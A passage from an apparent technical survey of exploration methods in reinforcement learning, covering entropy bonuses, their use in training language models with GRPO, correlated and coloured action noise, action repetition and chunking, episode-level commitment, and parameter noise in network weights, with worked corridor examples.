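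Before the agent has found the prize, both methods favour the policy with the most entropy, which chooses between the two moves with equal probability at every step. Counting future entropy doesn't make either direction better, because every cell offers the same two moves and all routes have the same number of steps left.

That policy has 10 bits of entropy per episode, where one fair coin toss counts as 1 bit, and reaches one end or the other in 1 episode out of 512. An agent that tosses a coin once in the middle and then keeps going in the same direction has 1 bit of entropy per episode and reaches an end every time.

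An entropy bonus rewards variety in the agent's sequences of moves, but in the corridor many sequences end in the same place. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 252 return the agent to its starting point. High entropy gives good coverage when different sequences lead to different places. In a branching cave with 1,024 separate end chambers, for example, an agent that tossed a coin at every fork would visit the chambers evenly, while one that chose left or right at the start of each episode and kept to it would reach only two of them.

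A policy that depends only on position can represent the single toss by choosing evenly in the middle cell, always going left in the cells to its left, and always going right in the cells to its right. An entropy bonus works against this policy in every cell except the middle one. Until a reward outweighs it, the bonus pushes the agent away from the behaviour that would find the prize.

### The bonus as an aid to training

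An entropy bonus can help even when there is nothing left to discover. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a grid of 25 squares, with a large reward in one corner and a smaller one in another. They calculated the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from sampled episodes, so it included every route, even those the agent would almost never take.

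Even so, about a quarter of the random starting points led to a policy that earned the smaller reward. With an entropy bonus that was gradually reduced during training, none did. The exact gradient already included both rewards, so missing data cannot explain the difference.

Part of the explanation is that a policy learns slowly once it is nearly certain. With two actions, the gradient on the difference between their scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 at 50/50 and 0.0099 at 99/1, so the same difference in value produces a gradient about 25 times smaller at 99/1. Ahmed and colleagues also changed the weights of a stuck policy in many random directions. None of the changes improved the return, which was flat there, but many improved the objective once it included entropy.

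Their results on simulated robots, where they set the policy's randomness directly, were mixed. In the Hopper and Walker tasks, the more random policies finished with two to eight times the reward of the least random one, and the best step size was ten times larger for the most random policy than for the least random. In HalfCheetah, a task with similar mechanics, all the policies finished with about the same reward.

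Other parts of the training procedure can also keep a policy from becoming certain too early. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) removed entropy from both networks in four Atari games. With its modified objectives, taking ten optimisation steps on the policy per update instead of one raised the policy's entropy and kept it stable. Randomness also has a use beyond exploration in games with hidden information, because opponents can exploit a predictable player.

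### One unknown action

Maximum-entropy learning has a probabilistic interpretation, but this does not necessarily make it a theory of exploration. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that maximum-entropy learning is equivalent to exact probabilistic inference when the outcomes of actions are deterministic, and to a form of approximate inference when they are random. Under this interpretation, the policy gives the probability that each action is optimal. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that these probabilities do not reflect what the agent does and does not know, and give a counterexample in which each episode is a single choice.

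Suppose there are $N$ actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives the same reward every time, either 2 or −2, and the agent initially thinks the two are equally likely. Each of the other actions gives slightly less than 1, say 0.999. The agent knows all of this except which reward action 2 gives.

The sensible plan is to try action 2 once. If it gives a reward of 2, the agent keeps choosing it and has no regret. If it gives −2, the agent has a regret of 3 compared with action 1 and never needs to try action 2 again. The regret averaged over the two cases is 1.5, however many episodes follow.

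An entropy-regularised agent uses only the average of the two possibilities, which is 0, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{estimate}/\beta}$. With ten actions and $\beta = 0.1$, it picks action 2 about once in 196,000 episodes. If action 2 pays 2, the agent loses about 1 point in each of those episodes. It often chooses one of eight actions that can give it no new information.

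Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes the agent try action 2 after about 25 episodes, but even after learning that action 2 gives a reward of 2, it picks that action only 23% of the time, compared with 99.96% at $\beta = 0.1$. Starting with a high $\beta$ and lowering it later solves this small problem, but needs more exploration as the number of actions grows. O'Donoghue and colleagues find that regret grows in proportion to $N$ even with the best fixed setting.

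The estimate of 0 is correct as an average, but it leaves out how uncertain the agent is. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) isolates this effect with two actions. One always gives a reward of 2. The other gives $x$ with probability $1/x$ and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is always 1. As $x$ rises from 1 to 10, the second action becomes more worth investigating, but the policy that maximises reward plus entropy doesn't change.

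O'Donoghue and colleagues fix the method by adding a term to each action's estimated reward that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The resulting algorithm, K-learning, still chooses actions with probabilities proportional to an exponential of these adjusted estimates. In the counterexample, it picks action 2 first with about 94% probability. Its average regret is at most 2.2, compared with 2 for posterior sampling, which draws one hypothesis that fits the data and acts as if it were true.

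When unexplored states are many steps away, the number of episodes needed to reach them with an entropy bonus can grow exponentially with the distance. In the deep-sea task from the previous section, every move right carries a small penalty. On a grid of 20 rows with $\beta = 0.01$, the maximum-entropy policy reaches the chest about once in 1.7 million episodes. The small penalties hardly change this policy, so it does far better than epsilon-greedy at $\epsilon = 0.1$, which needs about $10^{26}$ episodes. It is still slightly worse than choosing actions at random, which needs about a million, and each extra row roughly doubles the number of episodes it needs.

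O'Donoghue and colleagues ran the task with tables of values and with neural networks. In both cases, K-learning and posterior sampling worked on large grids, but soft Q-learning, a maximum-entropy version of Q-learning, did not.

### Long answers from language models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, the policy is the model and each action is a token (a word or part of a word). An episode is one answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. The reward usually arrives at the end, when a program checks the answer. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and raises the probability of the tokens in those that scored above the group's average. This training tends to make the model repeat a few ways of answering, and developers have often added an entropy bonus to prevent that.

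In *Magistral*, a report on Mistral's first reasoning model, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the entropy bonus unstable. When they trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics problems, its entropy fell despite the bonus. With the same bonus coefficient on a mixture of mathematics and code, entropy rose sharply.

Changing the limit that GRPO places on how much a token's probability can rise in one update gave better control of entropy. A higher limit lets rare tokens gain more when they appear in good answers. The change maintained entropy on mathematics and allowed it to fall on the mixture. It also adds randomness only where the reward supports it, whereas an entropy bonus pushes the policy towards unlikely tokens in good and bad answers alike. The comparison covers one small model, but it shows that a coefficient chosen on one dataset may not carry over to another.

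Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, attribute the instability to the length of the answers and the size of the vocabulary. The model they examined chooses from 152,064 tokens, of which fewer than five on average have a probability above one in a million. They argue that the bonus pushes hardest on the many unlikely tokens, and does so at every step.

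The argument about vocabulary is weaker than it looks because a softmax multiplies the gradient on a token's score by the token's probability, so the gradient is tiny for a one-in-a-million token. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out this part of the calculation.

Their point about length is stronger, because a mistake early in a derivation affects everything after it. If a bonus raises the chance of a damaging token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 at each step, the chance of at least one such token in an 8,000-token answer rises from 8% to 55%.

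The proposed alternative, Info-GRPO, resembles the single toss in the corridor. It samples 16 answers to each question, and for half of them it adds a randomly chosen seed number to the question. Training rewards the model for being confident when the question includes a seed, and adds a milder entropy bonus when it doesn't. Different seeds then lead to different lines of reasoning, each with little randomness.

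On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Info-GRPO beat plain GRPO by 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points on four models. With eight answers per problem, that is 4 to 10 more correct answers out of 240. Averaged over five benchmarks, the gain was 0.2 points on one model and 2.9 to 4.0 points on the other three.

A model can also have high entropy because it is wrong in many different ways. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, split the entropy of a model's answers into uncertainty about whether the answer is right, variety among right answers and variety among wrong ones. They compare two policies that are each right half the time:

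| Policy | Correct answer 1 | Correct answer 2 | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 49% | 1% |

Both policies have 1.57 bits of entropy, so an entropy bonus rewards them equally. But in 16 attempts, policy A has a 15% chance of finding its rarer correct answer, while policy B has a 99% chance of finding either of its correct answers.

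In their experiments on three models, GRPO with an entropy bonus kept entropy high but had low coverage on mathematics and science problems, meaning that a set of several answers was less likely to include a correct one. Their method, which gives more credit to the less likely answers among those with equal reward, had the best coverage on all three models. They repeated one comparison with other methods over three training runs, but that comparison did not include the entropy bonus.

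### When a tuned bonus is enough

The argument for keeping the bonus is that it is easy to add, needs almost no extra computation and often works. The agent has already computed its action probabilities, so computing the entropy takes one more line of code and no extra network, memory or episodes. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that maximum-entropy algorithms can do extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck.

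Recent comparisons support the entropy bonus when it is tuned. Nishimori and colleagues built a version of PPO without the bonus that scores a policy by the best of several tries, which gives the agent a reason to vary its actions. It beat PPO with an entropy bonus on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. On Craftax, a larger and more open-ended game, it was only competitive with PPO with a tuned bonus.

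Tuning takes the most effort, but soft actor-critic can reduce it by adjusting $\beta$ during training, raising it when entropy falls below a chosen target and lowering it when entropy is above. This would address the kind of drift that Rastogi and colleagues saw, although someone still has to choose the target. They also had to adjust the limit in their own replacement by hand, between 0.26 and 0.28, to keep entropy stable while training the larger of their two models.

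## What it means to behave consistently within an episode

In the corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once per episode and keeps walking in the chosen direction reaches the prize in half of its episodes, while one that tosses at every step reaches it in 1 of 1,024. Papers on exploration call the first agent's behaviour temporally correlated, consistent or coherent, often using the words interchangeably. These are three different properties, and an agent can have one of them and still explore poorly.

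Write the action as a function of the state and a random draw:

$$a_t = f(s_t, z_t).$$

Here $f$ is a fixed rule, such as a policy network, and $z_t$ is the random number (or list of numbers) that the agent uses at step $t$. With ordinary action noise, $z_t$ is new at every step and independent of the earlier draws. An agent can depart from this in three ways:

- Correlation over time: $z_t$ tends to resemble $z_{t-1}$, usually less and less as the steps get further apart.
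- State consistency: whenever a state recurs within an episode, the agent takes the same action there, so $s_t = s_u$ implies $a_t = a_u$.
- Commitment: the agent draws one $z$ at the start of the episode and uses it throughout, so $z_t = z$ at every step.

An agent that commits to one policy for a whole episode takes the same action whenever it returns to a state, provided $f$ adds no randomness of its own. Noise that is only correlated over time doesn't guarantee this, because the agent may return to a state many steps later, when the noise has changed.

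### Noise that persists from step to step

The classic way of adding persistent noise to continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, is the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists devised to describe a particle's velocity in a fluid. In discrete steps, scaled so that the noise keeps a variance of 1, it is

$$z_{t+1} = \rho z_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is a fresh Gaussian number. The correlation between draws $k$ steps apart is $\rho^k$. At $\rho = 0.85$, about a fifth of the correlation is left after 10 steps. If an object moves by $z_t$ at each step, its typical distance from the start after 100 steps is 10 units with independent noise, 34 with this process, and 100 if it keeps its first draw throughout.

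Any noise sequence is a sum of slow and fast waves. Coloured noise has a single parameter, $\kappa$, and the power of its waves at frequency $\omega$ is proportional to $1/\omega^\kappa$. White noise has $\kappa = 0$ and is uncorrelated across time steps. Pink noise has $\kappa = 1$, and red noise, which behaves like Brownian motion, has $\kappa = 2$. A higher $\kappa$ puts more of the power into slow waves, so the noise pushes in one direction for longer.

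Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Pink Noise Is All You Need*, tested colours on two off-policy algorithms and found that pink noise beat both white and Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise across a wide range of control tasks. Hollenstein, Martius and Piater (2023), in *Colored Noise in PPO*, then tried the same thing on-policy. PPO's network puts out a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and the agent acts by

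$$a_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t z_t.$$

They changed only the source of $z_t$. Each draw is still Gaussian, as PPO assumes, but successive draws are correlated. Over 16 tasks with 20 runs per setting, the best compromise was $\kappa = 0.5$, between white and pink noise. It did about as well as the best colour in 11 tasks, compared with 8 for white noise and 7 for pink. They suggest that this differs from the off-policy result because strongly correlated noise takes the agent further from the states its own mean policy would visit, while an on-policy method assumes that the two sets of states match.

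No noise colour was best everywhere. In the same maze, a simple point-like body learned best with red noise and a four-legged robot with white. This fits the mechanics, because a steady push carries a point across the maze but holds a leg joint in one position, and walking needs the joints to alternate. Persistent noise in the actions therefore need not produce persistent travel in one direction. *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026) also concludes that the best colour depends on the exploration a task requires, and proposes changing it on a schedule during training. Colour can also affect what the agent learns. In a simple linear control problem, *Pink Noise LQR* finds that colour leaves a given policy's average trajectory unchanged but alters its average cost, which changes which policy is best.

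With a short list of discrete actions, the simplest form of persistence is repetition. Dabney and colleagues proposed a rule called εz-greedy. When no repetition is running, the agent takes the greedy action with probability $1-\epsilon$. With probability $\epsilon$, it instead picks an action uniformly at random, draws a duration $n$ with probability proportional to $1/n^2$, and repeats the action for $n$ steps, whatever states it passes through. About 61% of these durations are a single step and 6% are ten steps or more. They compared this distribution with two alternatives on a chain whose larger rewards lie further along. The agent seldom got far enough when longer durations were exponentially rarer, and it explored nearly all the time when durations were spread evenly over a long range.

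In the plain corridor, an agent that follows this rule with $\epsilon = 1$ reaches the prize in about 1 episode in 12, which is 85 times as often as with coin tosses and a sixth as often as with the single toss. Repetition also takes up a larger share of the agent's steps than $\epsilon$. Dabney and colleagues capped durations at 10,000 steps in most experiments, which makes the average duration about 6. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent can therefore spend nearly 6% of its steps on random repetitions, while ordinary epsilon-greedy spends 1% on random actions.

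Action chunking replaces the repeated action with a planned sequence. The policy chooses the next $h$ actions together,

$$\pi(a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+h-1} \mid s_t),$$

and the agent carries them out without looking at the states in between. Engineers call this running open loop. Robotics researchers had used it mainly to imitate human demonstrations, and Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, brought it into reinforcement learning for robot arms, with chunks of five actions.

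Chunking gave no benefit by itself. Giving a standard algorithm a chunked policy with Gaussian noise lowered its success rate over 25 tasks from 67% to 61%. A second method trained a model of the action sequences in recorded data. At each decision, the agent sampled several candidate chunks from this model and took the one with the highest estimated value. This method reached 86%, compared with 63% when it used single actions. Some of that gain comes from faster learning, since an estimate over five actions carries value back five steps at a time. But the robot's gripper also moved further between measurements and paused less, so exploration probably improved too.

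### The same action in the same state

Independent noise can break a robot. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, had to stop a training run on a neck driven by tendons because the rapid changes in force were damaging the tendons. Their remedy, generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), makes the noise a function of the state:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \Theta\,\phi(s_t), \qquad \Theta_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{ij}^2).$$

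Here $\phi(s)$ is the output of the policy network's last hidden layer, called features, and $\Theta$ is a random matrix that converts these features into noise. The agent redraws $\Theta$ every $n$ steps. Between redraws, the same state always gets the same noise. Setting $n = 1$ gives noise that changes at every step, and setting $n$ to the length of the episode gives the older method that gSDE extends. Unlike parameter noise, the subject of the next section, gSDE doesn't change the policy's weights.

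On all four simulated walking tasks, redrawing every 8 steps gave a higher average return than redrawing once per episode, though some of the gaps were within the error bars. It also gave smoother movement than independent noise on all four tasks and a higher return on three. Raffin and colleagues explain that an agent that keeps one draw through a long episode sees too little variety. On the real neck, two hours of training with gSDE produced a controller as accurate as one that engineers had built from a physical model.

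How much state consistency helps the agent depends on the features. Suppose the corridor's cells are numbered with $x = 0$ in the middle, the untrained network's mean action is zero, and the agent steps right if $a_t$ is positive and left if it is negative. The agent draws $\Theta$ once per episode, with the same variance for every entry. If the only feature is a constant 1, the noise has the same sign in every cell, and the agent reaches the prize in 50% of episodes. With two features, the constant and the position $x$, the sign can change along the way, and the agent reaches the prize in 27% of episodes. With a separate feature for each cell, which is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere, the draws for different cells are unrelated. The agent then needs ten draws that all move it toward the prize, which happens in 1 episode of 1,024.

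All three agents are perfectly state-consistent, but the one with unrelated draws explores even less than an agent that tosses a coin at every step. Once it reaches two neighbouring cells whose actions point at each other, it moves back and forth between them until the episode ends. Over 10 steps it visits 3.0 different cells on average, compared with 5.2 for the coin-tossing agent.

### One draw for the whole episode

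Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies*, give the network the random draw as an extra input. Their method, MAESN, draws

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

at the start of the episode and then chooses actions from $\pi_\theta(a|s,z)$. Because $z$ passes through the whole network, it can switch the agent between entire plans, such as which of several blocks a robot hand should push. The agent still samples each action from $\pi_\theta$, so this is commitment without strict state consistency. In the same state it follows the same plan but not always the same movement.

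An untrained network has no reason to turn different values of $z$ into different plans, so Gupta and colleagues trained it on 100 related tasks, such as walking to 100 different goals. Each task $i$ has its own $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. Training adjusts them and the shared weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \Big[ R_i' - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big) \Big],$$

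where $R_i'$ is the return on task $i$ after one policy-gradient update to $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. The second term measures how far each task's distribution is from a standard Gaussian, and it keeps them all close to it. On a new task the agent can therefore start by drawing $z$ from the standard Gaussian and get, in effect, a random plan that suited some earlier task. It then shifts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ towards the draws that earn reward.

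They tested this on new tasks that gave reward only for success: pushing the right block, and moving a wheeled or a four-legged robot to an unseen goal. MAESN learned faster than training from scratch and than earlier methods that learn from related tasks, and it was the only method that adapted effectively on the four-legged robot. When they held $z$ at one value instead of redrawing it for each episode, the robot's paths covered a much narrower area, so the exploration came from redrawing $z$.

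The agent must first train on related tasks, and Gupta and colleagues gave it detailed rewards on those tasks, based on measures such as the distance to the goal. If a new task needs a kind of plan that none of the training tasks rewarded, no value of $z$ is likely to produce it.

### A corridor with swapped buttons

Suppose the agent moves by pressing button A or button B. In the plain corridor, A always moves it left and B always moves it right. In the swapped corridor, a fair coin toss for each cell decides before the first episode whether the two buttons are swapped there, and this never changes afterwards. The agent sees which cell it is in but not whether the buttons are swapped there.

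To reach the prize in 10 steps, the agent must press the correct button in each of 10 different cells. If its choices don't depend on the wiring, then averaged over all possible wirings, each press is correct with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so its chance of reaching the prize is 1 in 1,024. This is true however the agent randomizes its choices, whether with persistent noise, repeated buttons or a separate draw for each cell.

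For any particular wiring, their success rates can differ. Tossing a coin at each step, or drawing a button independently for each cell, succeeds on average once in 1,024 episodes whatever the wiring. Pressing one randomly chosen button throughout the episode succeeds half the time if all ten cells on the way to the prize are wired alike, which is true of one wiring in 512, and never otherwise.

An agent that commits to a direction reaches the prize in half of its episodes. Its $f$ has to turn the draw "right" into button B in some cells and button A in others, so the agent has to know which button moves it right in each cell. It can learn this without reward, by pressing a button and seeing where it ends up. If it always heads right and corrects its record after each wrong move, it fails at most ten times before it reaches the right-hand end.

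Dabney and colleagues ran a similar test on the deep-sea grid. On the ordinary version, where each action has the same effect everywhere, repeating actions did much better than epsilon-greedy. After they randomised the effects of the two actions in every state, repeating actions did no better than epsilon-greedy. They list other environments where repetition should fail, such as a grid full of mines or a maze that turns every few steps.

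None of the three definitions is enough to make behaviour coherent. A separate draw for each cell counts as commitment, since the agent could make all the draws at the start and treat the whole list as one large $z$. For behaviour to be coherent, $f$ must spread the draw across the states so that the actions work together. A constant feature does this in the plain corridor, and a learned network can do it where the actions have no uniform meaning. Recorded data did it for the robot arms, where chunks helped only once the agent drew them from sequences that had already moved objects.

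### When something unexpected happens

An agent can also be too persistent. In a version of the plain corridor with 11 steps, a warning light comes on at one of the first ten, chosen at random. The agent must press a stop button during that step, or the episode ends. Earlier training has taught it to press stop whenever it chooses an action while the light is on.

An agent that plans its whole episode in advance sees the light only if it comes on at the first step. It chooses the right direction half the time, so it succeeds in 1 in 20 episodes. An agent that repeats buttons for random durations obeys the light only if no repetition is running, and succeeds in about 1 in 50. A third agent commits to a direction but looks at the state before every step. It stops for the light, then walks on, and succeeds in half its episodes.

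| Rule | Plain corridor | Swapped corridor (average over wirings) | Plain corridor with warning light |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coin toss at every step | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Random button, repeated for a random time | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 50 |
| Separate draw for each cell, kept all episode | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| One button, all presses planned in advance | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 20 |
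| One button, checking the state at each step | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 |
| One direction, checking the state at each step | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

Committing to a sequence of actions is thus different from committing to a policy. Li and colleagues may have seen a drawback of committing to actions when they varied the chunk length on their tasks with three cubes. Longer chunks helped up to $h = 10$. At 25 the robot learned faster at first but ended up worse, and at 50 it never succeeded. They suspect either that the robot could no longer react in time or that such long sequences are too hard to learn, but the experiment doesn't show which.

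### Any mixture has a step-wise equivalent

A standard theorem seems to make it unnecessary for an agent to commit to one policy for a whole episode. Suppose the agent draws a policy from a mixture at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Then there is a single policy that chooses each action at random, using only the current state and the time, and that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the mixture does at every step. The theorem is in Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes*, and *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) restates it for any policy that depends on the past.

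The construction is short. Let the new policy choose each action as often as the mixture does in that state at that time:

$$\pi'_t(a|s) = P(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

Both start from the same distribution of states. If the state distributions agree at step $t$, the choice of $\pi'_t$ makes the joint distributions of state and action agree too. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state distributions also agree at step $t+1$, and so on to the end of the episode.

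Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a related result for policies that don't depend on time. If only the total (discounted) number of visits to each state and action has to match that of a history-dependent policy, then under mild conditions a policy that depends only on the current state is enough. Kuhn's theorem (1953) is a close relative in game theory. A player who remembers everything can replace a random choice among complete plans with random choices at each decision, without changing the probability of any outcome. The match extends to complete outcomes because Kuhn's player may use the whole history of the game.

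In the corridor, the step-wise equivalent of the single toss is the policy from the previous section that tosses a coin in the middle cell and then continues straight. It finds the prize just as often. Expected return depends only on the frequencies of states and actions, so no mixture of policies can have a higher expected return than the best step-wise policy. Any reason to draw a whole policy must therefore be something other than expected return.

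One reason is that the theorem guarantees that the equivalent policy exists but provides no easy way to find it. The formula uses the mixture's own frequencies, so someone has to run or simulate the mixture first. An entropy bonus steers the agent away from the equivalent policy until it has seen a reward. The policy also matches the mixture from only one starting point. If the episode begins three cells to the right of the middle, an agent that picks one direction at random for the whole episode can still head for either end, but the equivalent policy, which chooses at random only in the middle cell, always walks right.

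A second reason is that policies with the same action frequencies can produce different episodes. Laroche and colleagues use a task with a single state, where the agent either continues or stops. Suppose a policy continues nine times and then stops in every episode. A policy that looks only at the state can match its action frequencies by stopping with probability 1/10 at each step. Its episodes also last 10 steps on average, but fewer than 4% of them last exactly 10. Laroche and colleagues present their theorem as a tool for extending proofs, and they still list diverse behaviour as a reason to use a group of policies.

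Individual episodes matter when the agent has only a few. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, study agents that try to spread their visits evenly over the states. Policies that depend only on the current state are sufficient for an even spread on average. They generally fall short when the spread must be even within a single episode, where a deterministic policy with memory can be optimal. For example, suppose a revolving door sends the agent from a hall into the left or right room at random, and the agent walks back and then chooses a room itself. With memory, it picks the room it has not seen and always sees both. Without memory, it sees both half the time, although on average it visits the two rooms equally often. Mutti and colleagues also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so an efficient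 general method is unlikely to exist.

The theorem also assumes that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. Suppose an agent passes ten forks in a row, where the two paths rejoin after each fork, and a door at the end opens only if it went right every time. The screen shows only the current fork. An agent that picks "always left" or "always right" with equal probability at the start opens the door in half its episodes. The step-wise policy with the same action frequencies chooses at random at each fork and opens the door in 1 of 1,024 episodes. DQN, which sees only the last four frames, has the same problem when an earlier choice affects the outcome but leaves no trace in those frames.

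## Adding noise to a network's weights

An agent that keeps one random draw for a whole episode explores well only if the draw makes its actions in different states work together. With parameter noise, the agent adds the draw to the weights of its policy network, and how the network shares weights between states determines what the perturbed policy does. The designer doesn't have to specify any plans in advance, but has little control over which plans the agent tries.

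### Early work on robots

Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber (2008), in *State-Dependent Exploration for Policy Gradient Methods*, describe a robot that must leave a labyrinth within a time limit and whose policy is to drive straight. If it adds fresh noise to its steering at every step, it sometimes wiggles past a wall. Most of the wiggles do not contribute to that success, but the learning algorithm cannot tell which ones do. The paper proposes adding an offset that is a function of the state and keeping that function fixed for the episode. The robot's rule might then become "if there is a wall ahead, veer a little left", and if it gets out, the algorithm can attribute the success to that one change. gSDE, described in the previous section, extends this method.

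When the policy and the offset are both linear, the offset is the same thing as parameter noise. With a state vector $x$, a weight matrix $\Theta$ and a random matrix $Z$ of the same shape,

$$a = \Theta x + Z x = (\Theta + Z)\,x.$$

One test of the idea used a simulated robot arm that learned to catch a falling ball in 500-step episodes. Of 100 training runs with one draw per episode, 68 produced a policy that caught the ball quickly and held it. With ordinary noise at every step, 7 did. On a simpler task, moving towards a target point on a line, a single draw cut the training episodes needed by a factor of 2.8 when episodes lasted 5 steps and by a factor of 16 when they lasted 60. Longer episodes contain more randomness only if the agent redraws at every step.

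Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues (2010), in *Parameter-exploring policy gradients*, moved all the randomness into the weights. Their agent keeps a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every weight. At the start of an episode it draws each weight $\theta_i$ from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$, and from then on it acts deterministically. After an episode with return $R$, it updates

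$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i + \eta\,(R - b)\,\frac{\theta_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average return. If a weight came out above its mean in an episode that went better than usual, the mean rises.

The update does not differentiate the policy, so the policy can be any program with adjustable numbers. Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring Parameter Space in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay upright while heavy objects hit it. The policy had 1,111 weights and controlled 11 joints, which should favour adding noise to the actions because there are far fewer actions than weights to perturb. REINFORCE, which adds noise to the actions, learned faster for the first 500 episodes but needed twice as many episodes as the weight-noise method to find a stable posture.

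### What weight noise does to a linear policy

A boat travels down a river past ten buoys. At each buoy it shifts sideways by $a = w \cdot x$ metres, where $x$ is a vector describing the buoy and $w$ is a vector of weights. Training has left all the weights at zero, so without noise the boat goes straight. At the start of each trip, parameter noise adds a Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$ to each weight.

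If $x$ is 1 at every buoy, the policy has one weight, and its noise $z$ shifts the boat by $z$ metres each time. After ten buoys the boat has drifted $10z$ metres to one side, typically about 1 metre.

Now let $x$ have ten entries, with a 1 for the current buoy and 0 for the others. Each buoy has its own weight, so the ten shifts are unrelated and partly cancel. The typical drift is 0.32 metres, the same as with independent action noise of the same size. With this input, weight noise differs from action noise only if the boat passes the same buoy twice.

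Networks usually mix shared and separate weights. If $x$ contains the constant 1 as well as the ten separate entries, the typical drift is 1.05 metres, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weight. The shift at each single buoy has also grown, from 0.10 to 0.14 metres, because two noisy weights are now active there. In general, as Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber show, the noise in the action has standard deviation

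$$\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i\sigma_i)^2},$$

which is $\sigma$ times the length of the state vector when every weight has the same noise.

A state of $(3, 4)$ has length 5, so $\sigma = 0.1$ produces action noise of 0.5. Recording the same state in units a hundred times smaller makes it $(300, 400)$ and raises the action noise to 50. A state of all zeros gets no noise, and a hundred inputs of size 1 give ten times the noise of a single such input. The amount of exploration therefore changes from state to state, and a designer who chooses $\sigma$ without looking at the inputs doesn't know how large it will be.

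### Making it work in a deep network

In a deep network, each layer's output is the next layer's input, so changing one layer alters the size of the noise in the layers above it. Plappert and colleagues had to deal with this before they could usefully perturb networks with more than a million weights. They tested the method with three standard algorithms: DQN, DDPG and TRPO. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is an off-policy method for continuous actions, in which one network computes the action and another estimates its value. TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is an on-policy method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

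With DQN and DDPG, the agent stores the steps of each perturbed episode in its memory and uses them to train the unperturbed weights. It discards the perturbation when the episode ends. TRPO has to learn from data collected by the policy it is training, so it uses a modified policy gradient that treats the weights as random draws.

The same noise affects different layers differently, so a designer would have to choose a separate $\sigma$ for each one. Layer normalisation let Plappert and colleagues use one $\sigma$ for all the layers they perturbed. It takes a layer's outputs for a given input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do outputs of 4, 8 and 12, so if noise doubles all of a layer's outputs, the next layer receives the same input. Normalisation also fixes the length of the output vector. With 512 outputs,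 the length is $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$ in every state, which removes much of the dependence on state size that affects the linear policy.

**Adaptive scaling.** That one $\sigma$ still has to be the right size, and the right size changes as the network learns. They let the designer specify how much the *actions* should change and adjust $\sigma$ until they do. At regular intervals the program measures the distance $d$ between the perturbed and unperturbed policies on stored states, and compares it with a target $\delta$:

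$$\sigma \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1.01\,\sigma & \text{if } d(\pi, \tilde\pi) \le \delta \\ \sigma / 1.01 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the Atari experiments the program did this every 50 steps, so doubling $\sigma$ takes 70 adjustments, or 3,500 steps.

For DDPG, $d$ is the root-mean-square difference between the two policies' actions. Setting $\delta = 0.2$ then gives changes of the same typical size as Gaussian action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. For DQN, they turn each network's outputs into probabilities with a softmax and take the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The target is the divergence between the greedy policy and epsilon-greedy:

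$$\delta = -\log\left(1 - \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{|A|}\right).$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ with two actions, $\delta$ is 0.051, which is the divergence between probabilities of 50/50 and 66/34.

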